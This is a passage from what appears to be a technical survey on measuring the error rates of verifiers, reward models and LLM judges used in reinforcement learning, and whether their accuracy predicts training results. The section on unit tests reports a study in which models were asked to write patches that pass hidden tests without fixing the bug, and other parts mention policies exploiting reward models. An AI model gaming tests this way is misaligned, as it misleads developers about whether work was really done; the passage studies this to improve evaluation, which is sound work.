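The test results apply only to the exact critic tested, so developers need to freeze the model version, the prompt, the settings and the code that extracts the final answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. Plesner and colleagues tested their judges in the configuration they would use for training, with up to three criteria per call and little reasoning. When they ran Opus 4.6 that way, it matched its own more careful labels on only 95.5% of criteria, and some of the difference was ordinary variation between runs.

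### What each metric measures

| Metric | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the label | Which kind of error the critic makes |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of TPR and 1 − FPR | How many accepted outputs are wrong |
| Precision | Share of accepted outputs that are good | Good outputs that the critic rejects |
| Recall | Another name for TPR | Bad outputs that the critic accepts |
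| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Bad outputs that the critic correctly rejects |
| ROC-AUC | Chance that a random good output scores above a random bad one, with ties counting half | Where in the score range the errors lie |
| Calibration | Whether outputs with a score of 0.8 are good 80% of the time | Whether scores separate good outputs from bad |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of labelled pairs that the critic puts in the right order | The size of the score differences |

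Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, and 100 of 1,000 outputs are correct. The verifier accepts 90 of the correct outputs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90%, but half of the outputs it accepts are wrong. A program that rejected everything would also have an accuracy of 90% on this set. Precision and F1 change with the share of correct outputs even though the verifier's error rates stay the same:

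| Share of outputs correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Even a useless critic can have a high F1. When 90% of outputs are correct, a program that accepts everything scores 0.95, slightly higher than the verifier.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing LLM judges because it doesn't depend on the share of good outputs or on which class counts as positive. It equals (J + 1)/2, where J is the Youden index, so both measures rank judges identically. Their aim is to compare how often different models pass a test. For training, a drawback of balanced accuracy is that it weights both kinds of error equally. A verifier with a TPR of 0.80 and no false positives has the same J as one with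 a TPR of 1.00 and an FPR of 0.20. If 10% of outputs are correct, the first accepts only correct outputs, while 64% of the outputs the second accepts are wrong. The results should therefore include both TPR and FPR.

ROC-AUC suits critics that give graded scores, because it needs no threshold. But it averages over the whole range of scores, while training favours outputs with the highest scores. Suppose a critic separates good outputs from bad perfectly, except that 10 of 1,000 bad outputs receive the highest scores. Its ROC-AUC is 0.99, although its ten highest-scoring outputs are all bad. Ranking accuracy has the same problem.

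Calibration is useful for reading a score as a probability or setting a threshold, but on its own it is weak evidence that a critic is good. If 40% of outputs are good, a critic that gives every output a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

Ranking accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Razin and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the critic's score difference has the same sign as the true difference, so a tie between a good and a bad output is an error. By that rule, the verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 ranks 81% of good–bad pairs correctly, ties 18% and reverses 1%. If ties count half, its ranking accuracy is 90%, the same as its balanced accuracy.

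Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can still make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write. Developers can check for this without labels by computing the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs to each prompt. To compare reward models this way, they first need to put the scores on a common scale.

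### Accuracy within a prompt

*GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, points out that GRPO depends on the critic's ability to rank outputs for the same prompt, because it compares outputs only within a prompt. A metric that pools all prompts can fail to show that the critic is completely unable to do this.

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A verifier accepts every answer to an easy prompt and rejects every answer to a hard one. Over the whole set, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.10, the same as in the earlier example. But all answers to the same prompt get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. Conversely, a critic that scores every answer to some prompts 20 points too high looks inaccurate in a pooled comparison, but the error doesn't affect the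 advantages because GRPO subtracts it along with the group mean.

The remedy is to compute ranking accuracy separately for each prompt and then average. Random error still matters within a prompt. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a judge whose scores equal the target reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ². Subtracting the group mean from a group of G outputs leaves noise with variance σ²(1 − 1/G). If G is 8 and the noise is as large as the spread of true quality within the group, an output one standard deviation better than average receives a negative advantage about 14% of the time. For an output half a standard deviation better, this happens about 30% of the time. Most outputs in a group lie less than one standard deviation from the mean, so their advantages have the wrong sign more than 14% of the time.

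A rubric judge gives many verdicts, which are then combined into a weighted total to produce the reward. For example, a rubric might have one criterion worth 10 points and nine worth 1 point each. Answer A meets the large criterion and three small ones, for 13 points. Answer B meets only the nine small ones, for 9 points. If the judge overlooks the large criterion in answer A, A's score drops to 3 and B wins. The judge got 19 of 20 verdicts right, which is 95% agreement on single items, but still ranked the two answers incorrectly. Mistakes can also cancel. If no answer meets a criterion but the judge credits all of them with it, the differences between their scores don't change.

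Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their agreement scores, which count criteria without weights. Their screening results suggest that higher agreement on criteria can go with lower agreement on total scores. Grok 4.20 matched the reference on 79.1% of criteria and had a rank correlation with it of 0.96, while GLM 4.7 matched on 84.5% and had a rank correlation of 0.53. The correlations are presumably between total scores, since yes-or-no verdicts with 79% agreement could not have a correlation of 0.96. They are rough because they come from few answers. Those answers are to different prompts, so the correlations don't measure ranking within a prompt either.

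### How many labels are enough

If a critic is right on 85% of 500 independent outputs, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±3 points. The TPR and FPR are less certain because each uses only part of the set. If 50 of the 500 outputs are correct, a measured TPR of 0.90 has a margin of about ±8 points, while the FPR, which uses the other 450, has a margin of about ±3.

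When a test finds no errors, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, so this case needs a different calculation. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in 300 bad outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none does not rule out a rate near 1%. In general, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n after zero errors in n cases. That limit is about 6% for the 50 verdicts that the two experts reviewed and about 3% for the 101 accepted counterexamples. Such rates matter in training because, even at 1%, a step with 2,000 bad outputs would contain about 20 false acceptances.

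These calculations assume independent outputs, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Xin measured this with 24,998 groups of eight answers by a 1.5-billion-parameter model to mathematics problems. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. The effective number of independent outputs in a group of k with correlation ρ is:

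effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For k = 8 and ρ = 0.53, the result is 1.7, so eight labelled answers to one problem give about as much information about the overall error rate as two answers to different problems. Xin notes that shared difficulty may explain much of the correlation, but the loss of information is the same whatever the cause. Xin computed the correlation from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, without the human labels, so it is a rough guide to how real errors cluster. It also varied by answer format, from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for those with square roots.

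This creates a trade-off, because comparisons within a prompt need several outputs. At Xin's correlation, spreading 500 labels over about 62 prompts with eight outputs each would widen the ±3-point margin to about ±7, while using 250 prompts with two outputs each would widen it to about ±4. More prompts with fewer outputs each usually make better use of a labelling budget. The standard way to calculate the interval from real data is to resample whole prompts rather than single outputs.

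Breaking results down by category leaves fewer labels for each estimate. Xin's estimate of the correlation for large numbers was 0.0 with 29 groups and 0.66 with 243. The screening by Plesner and colleagues appears to have used only about 110 criteria, since one criterion was 0.9% of the set. With that many criteria, an accuracy near 85% has a margin of about ±7 points, and many of the 52 candidates scored between 78% and 87%. Comparing two critics on the same outputs is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because only the outputs on which they differ affect the result. If, out of 500 outputs, only the first critic is right on 20 and only the second is right on 10, their accuracies differ by 2 points, with a margin of about ±2.

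### When the labels are wrong

Reference labels contain errors, sometimes many. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has wrong reference solutions and that about 20% of PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps, has wrong labels.

Even random label errors can distort the results badly when correct outputs are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct, a labeller who is wrong 5% of the time marks 95 of the correct outputs and 45 of the wrong ones as correct. About a third of the outputs labelled correct are therefore wrong. The verifier rejects most of those 45, and each rejection counts as a mistake, so its measured TPR is 0.64 although its true TPR is 0.90. The measured FPR hardly changes, at 0.105.

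Errors shared by the checker and the labels make the checker look more accurate than it is, and they are harder to notice than errors in only one of them. Xin's labellers read the reference answer beside the candidate answer. If the reference was wrong, a labeller who trusted it would make the same mistake as the checker, and the test would count the checker's wrong verdict as correct.

Reviewers should re-examine a random sample of the cases where the critic and the label agree, as well as every case where they disagree. Checking only the disagreements biases the results in the critic's favour, because it removes the label errors that count against the critic but leaves the errors that the two share.

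Many developers now use a stronger language model as the labeller. Plesner and colleagues call such a model a golden verifier, as distinct from an oracle, a hypothetical judge that is always right. Agreement with a golden verifier shows that a cheap critic gives much the same verdicts as an expensive one on the outputs tested. This helps developers save money and reject very weak critics, but it doesn't establish that either model is correct. If a golden verifier is right on 90% of items and a critic agrees with it on 85%, the critic's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how many mistakes the two share.

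Using several golden verifiers gives some idea of their errors. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, one of them must be wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed on 15.6% of criteria, so at least one of them has an error rate of 7.8% or more. All three golden verifiers agreed on 81.5% of criteria, but they may share biases, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right. Opus 4.6 matched the majority vote on 97.1% of criteria, but it cast one of the three votes, so this is not strong evidence of its accuracy. Measuring the verifiers' accuracy requires a modest set of careful human labels, including some on criteria where all three agreed.

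### Comparing whole reward functions

Researchers in robotics and simulated control have developed measures that compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. In these settings, the reward is usually given at each step and depends on the current state, the action and the next state.

The measures must not count differences that don't affect what a policy should do. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant creates such a difference. So does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. Over an episode, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they can't change which of two policies is better.

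*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by scaling and shaping. EPIC first converts each function to a standard form by subtracting averages over random actions and states, which removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC doesn't require a model of how the environment responds to actions, but it needs a reference reward function and must be able to query both functions freely.

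When a critic scores only finished outputs, each episode has a single step, and shaping adds a constant to all scores for the same prompt. EPIC's first stage then reduces to subtracting each prompt's average score. The equivalent method for a language-model critic is to subtract each prompt's average from both the critic's scores and the reference labels, then correlate the remainders. This gives a graded version of within-prompt accuracy.

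The choice of transitions limits EPIC, just as the choice of outputs limits a test set. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance guarantees little loss of true reward, but the guarantee weakens if the trained policies visit transitions that are rare in the chosen collection. To demonstrate this, they built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. On transitions from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 of a learned reward that produced a near-expert policy. Yet the policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, against −5.2 for training on the true reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 only when the transitions came from a mixture of random and expert movement.

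*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first stage queries learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are unreliable. Its alternative, DARD, uses only transitions the environment allows, but requires a model of how the environment behaves.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. These distances ignore scaling, shaping, and changes in how reward is divided among the possible next states that leave each action's expected reward the same. Computing them requires a reference reward and at least samples of what happens after each action. The paper proves that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss of true reward from above and below, so the distance is small if and only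 if that loss is small. It also shows that EPIC has neither bound when the loss is measured relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

In larger environments, STARC estimates can be inaccurate in absolute terms. Skalse and colleagues compared a robot-arm reward with a shaped version of itself, for which the true distance is zero, and estimated about 0.9. Sampling noise is probably the cause, because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase the total. The estimates still put the candidate rewards in the expected order, from the shaped copy to the exact opposite.

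Both measures need a reference reward function, which developers usually lack. Wang and colleagues propose a method that uses automatically ranked policies and needs only pairs of trajectories (records of complete runs) in which one is preferred to the other. The method assumes all the preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy and uses them to estimate the long-run value of each action. It trains a starting policy to imitate the rejected trajectories, then improves that policy in small steps, which in theory yields a series of policies whose order of quality is known. The evaluator runs each policy, adds up the reward that the candidate function gives it, and checks whether the candidate ranks the policies in the same order. The score is the average rank correlation, from −1 to 1. Scaling the reward, shifting it by a constant or shaping it does not change the score.

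In a gridworld where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, the true reward and a shaped copy both scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for an irrelevant goal lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. An earlier method that only compares pairs of trajectories gave all four rewards a perfect score. The ranked-policy method can still miss the error in a reward like Mirage, because the policies between the rejected and the preferred behaviour may never visit the place where it gives too much reward. Wang and colleagues therefore say that a high score validates a reward only for the behaviour that the trajectories cover.

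## What errors each kind of critic makes

Researchers have measured the errors of most kinds of critic. In their survey of many of these results, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends less on its general type than on what it tests and who built it. The original papers mostly support this, although one of the survey's best-known figures does not measure what it seems to.

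### Rule checkers

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong open model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset, so almost every accepted answer was right. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, which means that 5% to 22% of correct answers were rejected. The rejected answers included 45°, where the reference gave the same angle as π/4. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, precision stayed at 0.98 or above but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

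GPT-4o labeled each answer by whether it matched the reference. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 answers (kappa of 0.93), though the people also treated the reference as correct.

Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. This percentage is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers, so it can be high even when a checker rejects few correct answers. For example, if 86% of all answers were correct, a checker that rejected only 10% of the correct ones and accepted no wrong ones would produce the same figure.

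A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin gave four configurations rewritten reference answers that were still correct, and scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle:

| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up, then exact match | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
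| Exact match, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify library, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify library, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Few of the failures had much to do with mathematics. With the setting for LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for formulas, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could cause one. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without those, the acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

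The configuration in the second row never rejected a correct answer that it could read. All its failures were crashes or similar faults, which require a different fix than wrong rejections do.

The same configuration also wrongly accepts some answers, because it treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. When Xin tested it on answers that were off by one, it accepted all of those whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the others. Its false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, is therefore the share of references that were that large, and it would be zero on a dataset of small whole numbers.

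Crude rule checkers can accept many wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested a mathematics checker that took the first number in the output, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring an explicit marker before the final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. For tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, adding checks cut the number of wrong calls accepted from 437 of 500 to zero. These zeros apply only to the cases tested, but the results show that the claim that rule checkers rarely accept wrong answers holds only for well-built checkers.

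### Unit tests

A wrong program can pass its unit tests if they don't include the inputs on which it fails. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests for HumanEval's programming problems 80-fold, and models' pass rates fell by as much as 19.3–28.9%. The audit of leaky tests described earlier found that some of the programs that only stricter tests reject are correct, so a fall of this kind overstates how many wrong programs had been passing.

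Coding agents face the harder task of patching a bug in a real software project from a description, and hidden tests check whether the patch works. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, for 49 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on the same 6 to 12 inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tests, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs.

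These are shares of tasks, found by a model that was trying to cheat, so they shouldn't be read as false-positive rates. A patch can also differ from the reference without being wrong. If we count only differences on inputs the bug report mentions, the shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.

Rajan checked 873 patches written in good faith, taken from the training data of an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, and none was identical to the reference. 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report describes, and a language model that reviewed these cases judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. That figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the verdicts of two reviewing models are combined. No person labelled any of the cases. If the estimate is about right, these tests are less precise than a good mathematics checker, but far better than the adversarial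 results suggest.

The opposite error, rejecting a correct fix, may be more common in such tasks. A hidden test may require a detail of the reference patch, such as a particular error message, that is missing from the bug report. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited tasks from the training set SWE-Gym and found that 55% of those it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. According to Rajan, an OpenAI audit found the same fault in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose those 138 because models performed inconsistently on them, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark of 500.

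Tests written by language models are especially prone to rejecting correct patches. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block cheating patches, 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference patch. Rajan also cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which ran model-written test suites against many correct and incorrect patches for each task. Only 9.21% of the suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

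Loosening the tests makes them reject fewer correct patches but accept more incorrect ones. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), model-written first drafts of the tests rejected 68.0% of one coding agent's correct patches and 80.9% of another's. Revision lowered these rates to 34.0% and 48.9% but raised the false-positive rates by 16.2 and 17.5 points. The Youden index (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) still improved by 17.8 and 14.5 points. The audit covered 30 tasks whose tests the pipeline had selected for revision, so the first drafts were probably worse than average. Another language model labeled the patches as correct or incorrect.

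Tightening a test suite can make it reject correct solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests, gave 53 of the 500 tasks new tests tied to the reference patch. Its developers found these tests and revised or removed them. Anyone who tightens a test suite should therefore run it on several independently written correct solutions, as well as on the wrong ones it is supposed to reject.

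### Judges with and without an answer key

Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that LLM judges lean towards accepting answers. Their main figures, 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a judge on one model's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500. The judge wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81, so the survey's figures are percentages of all 500 answers. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, so both rates must be higher than the survey's figures.

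How much higher depends on how many answers were correct. The same model scores 52% on MATH-500 elsewhere in the paper. Cai and colleagues found that a rule checker wrongly rejected another 10.4% of the 500 answers and wrongly accepted none, so the true share of correct answers was probably between 52% and 62%. If so, the judge accepted 70–90% of the wrong answers and rejected 26–31% of the correct ones.

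The Youden index is zero or slightly below. However the 500 answers split into correct and wrong, the two error rates add up to at least 0.96, so the index cannot exceed 0.04. The judge's verdicts therefore gave almost no information about whether these answers were correct.

This is probably not typical of judges that have a reference answer. Cai and colleagues say their judge received only the problem and the proposed solution, so it had to assess the answer without a reference. Huang and colleagues tested six small general-purpose models that did receive the reference. The models' precision on the four mathematics datasets was between 0.94 and 0.997, and every model made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances on every dataset. For every 1,000 correct answers in the hardest dataset, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 120 of them and accepted about 19 wrong answers. These are counts rather than rates,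 but they show little sign of a lean towards accepting.

Huang and colleagues also found a worse problem, which ordinary outputs may not reveal: some judges accept answers with no content, even when the prompt includes the reference answer.

Models trained to score solutions can instead reject too many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers who ran the test made the wrong solutions by corrupting correct ones, which may have made them easy to spot. The score threshold chosen for accepting a solution also partly determines which kind of error is more common.

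### Rubric judges

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, built a benchmark of 3,486 decisions about whether an answer meets a single criterion from an instruction-following rubric. They first had four models grade whole lists of criteria and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then reconsidered the disputed criteria one at a time, and those they now agreed on went into the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments about the rest, and the criteria on which those two agreed went into the hard set.

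GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set but only 56.0% on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on the hard set. o3 had the best result there, 84.8%, but it had helped to set the labels. Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in the final labelling, scored 83.0%.

Judges err less often on an ordinary rubric than these figures suggest, because even the easy set contains only criteria on which the models had disagreed at some point. The labels are also imperfect. Two people checked 160 of them and agreed with 85.0%, so even a perfect judge might not score much above 85%.

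Accuracy depends heavily on how developers ask for the verdicts. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it graded one criterion at a time and explained its reasoning first. Grading the whole list at once lowered this to 70.4%, and leaving out the reasoning as well lowered it to 63.4%. The least accurate arrangement, one call per answer with no reasoning, is also the cheapest, which makes it tempting in training because a run needs so many verdicts.

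A comparison by Pan and colleagues hints at whether each judge is too generous or too strict, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. Three judges graded the same answers from a small model, using the whole list of criteria at once and no reasoning. GPT-5.1 gave the answers 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%. GPT-4o was less accurate than GPT-5.1 on the hard set, so it was probably too generous, much as GPT-4o-mini was in the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. When the judges graded one criterion at a time with reasoning, the range across all three narrowed to 62–74%.

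Accuracy also varied with the kind of criterion. GPT-4o was right 79.0% of the time about tone and style, but only 61.3% of the time about whether things came in the required order. A few lines of code can often check order, so using code instead of the judge for those criteria is an easy improvement.

### Formal proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean comes closest to an exact critic. The policy writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program, the kernel, checks every step. But the kernel only checks the proof of the formal statement, so the reward can still be wrong if that statement mistranslates the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. They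 also cite a system that automatically translates a model's answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, well below that of an ordinary rule checker in mathematics.

### Why the rates move

A frozen critic's error rates depend on the outputs it judges, and they can change greatly with the strength of the model that wrote them. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhou and colleagues with a judge that had no reference answers. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. This is probably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

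Suppose that throughout training the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and half of all answers are correct. The rise in the false-positive rate would then lift the acceptance rate on the training curve from 61% to 86.5% with no increase in correct answers, and the Youden index would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not successive stages of one training run, so the change within a run may be smaller, although training is supposed to make the policy stronger.

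False rejections can increase for a related reason. In the same experiment, the judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If a policy gets 5% of its correct answers from problems like the hardest quarter and the rest from easy ones, the judge rejects about 3% of its correct answers. If the policy improves until 25% come from hard problems, the judge rejects nearly 13%, so the measured gain understates the real one. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in rule checkers, whose recall was lower on answers from strong reasoning models than on answers from weaker ones, apparently because the problems that only strong models solve tend to have complicated answers.

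A judge's error rates also depend on how the answers it checks were selected. Some developers send an answer to a judge only after a rule checker has rejected it. On the hardest dataset in the study by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge, had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.88 over all answers. On the answers that a rule checker had rejected, which included few of the easy cases, its precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.34, so it missed about two-thirds of the correct answers that the checker had wrongly rejected.

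An error rate applies only to a particular critic, configuration and population of outputs, and changing any of them can change the rate a lot. Published rates are useful for deciding which errors to look for first, such as answers a rule checker rejects for their format or over-specified tests in a coding benchmark, but they don't replace a test on the policy's own outputs.

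## Does held-out accuracy predict the result of training?

Held-out accuracy only partly predicts the result of training. Reward models with very low accuracy usually produce poor policies, but among reasonably accurate reward models, the most accurate often does not produce the best policy.

In most experiments on this question, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models on labelled outputs, train a copy of the same policy on each one, and correlate accuracy with the true gain. Each reward model supplies only one data point, however many labels were used to measure its accuracy, and each data point requires at least one training run. Most of the correlations below come from fewer than 20 reward models, so they are rough estimates.

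### Two studies from 2024

Wen and colleagues made ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data. They then treated each of the ten as the true reward and the other nine as critics, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised a policy against each reward model, using both best-of-n selection and PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they divided the true gain from optimising the critic by the true gain from optimising the true reward itself. A ratio of 1 means the critic's errors did not reduce the true gain.

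Accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of labelled comparisons, had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, though 0.61 seems stronger than that. But a developer who picked the most accurate reward model would often miss the best one. Under PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate reward model had an average 1/rank of 0.52. The average would be 1 if that policy always ranked first, and about 0.31 if the reward model were chosen at random from nine.

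The correlation may be lower among reward models that developers would choose between. Flipping labels at random produces reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are, while reward models from different teams also differ in their biases. The 90 pairs also aren't independent, since they come from only ten policies per method.

In the model with independent, normally distributed errors, accuracy alone determines how much of a gain is real. Wen and colleagues compared that prediction with their best-of-n results, and some pairs of critic and true reward were far from it. When one reward model served as the true reward, the true score barely fell however hard they optimised. When a different reward model served as the true reward, the true score fell under nearly every critic, including critics of similar accuracy.

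In the same study, the test sets that best predicted the PPO result compared good outputs with middling ones, while those that best predicted the best-of-n result compared middling outputs with poor ones. PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks outputs that are already good. Labelling five outputs per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with the PPO result only from 0.64 to 0.67, and had no clear benefit when the number of human comparisons was held fixed. Calibration error had a correlation of only 0.06 with the PPO result.

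Sampling the test outputs from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction. This may be only weak evidence against testing on on-policy outputs, because random label noise probably makes a reward model worse on all kinds of output at once. If so, the choice of test outputs would matter little.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead of a simulated true reward. Nine leading public reward models each scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. From each set of 16, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with another answer. They then trained a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from a fixed collection of better and worse outputs. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a site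 where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes. The best trained model was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

The researchers then tested how well 12 metrics in 12 domains had predicted the votes. Plain accuracy on human preferences predicted them best, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark overall. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

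With nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried dozens of combinations of metric and domain on the same nine models, so the highest correlations would be partly due to luck. DPO is also an easier test of whether accuracy predicts the result of training. The reward model labels the starting model's outputs once and has no further role, so the policy can't drift towards new outputs that the reward model overrates.

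### Selection is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on a single benchmark with their results in both best-of-n selection and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished queries from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five domains, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. In the sixth, it should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

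Malik and colleagues tested selection by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven established benchmarks. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose.

The PPO experiments used 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable model trained by DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly produced policies close to the DPO model's average, so the benchmark roughly predicted PPO results only at the low end. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models came from a different branch of the policy's model family, or their training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

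The comparison gives little information about over-optimisation, because it uses the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs over a range of settings. If the policy peaked before it began exploiting the reward model, the later decline would not affect that reward model's result. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model into their own set-up instead of downloading the model.

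The result of best-of-n selection is easier to predict than that of reinforcement learning because the policy stays the same. The reward model only has to rank a few outputs from a fixed distribution, and the size of the score differences doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Choosing the best of 16 outputs also changes the output distribution only slightly, with a KL divergence of about 1.8. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, and it repeatedly scores outputs from a policy that earlier updates have changed.

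### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A perfectly accurate reward model can still teach slowly if its scores for the policy's outputs are too close together. Razin and colleagues measure this by the *reward variance*, the variance of those scores within a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

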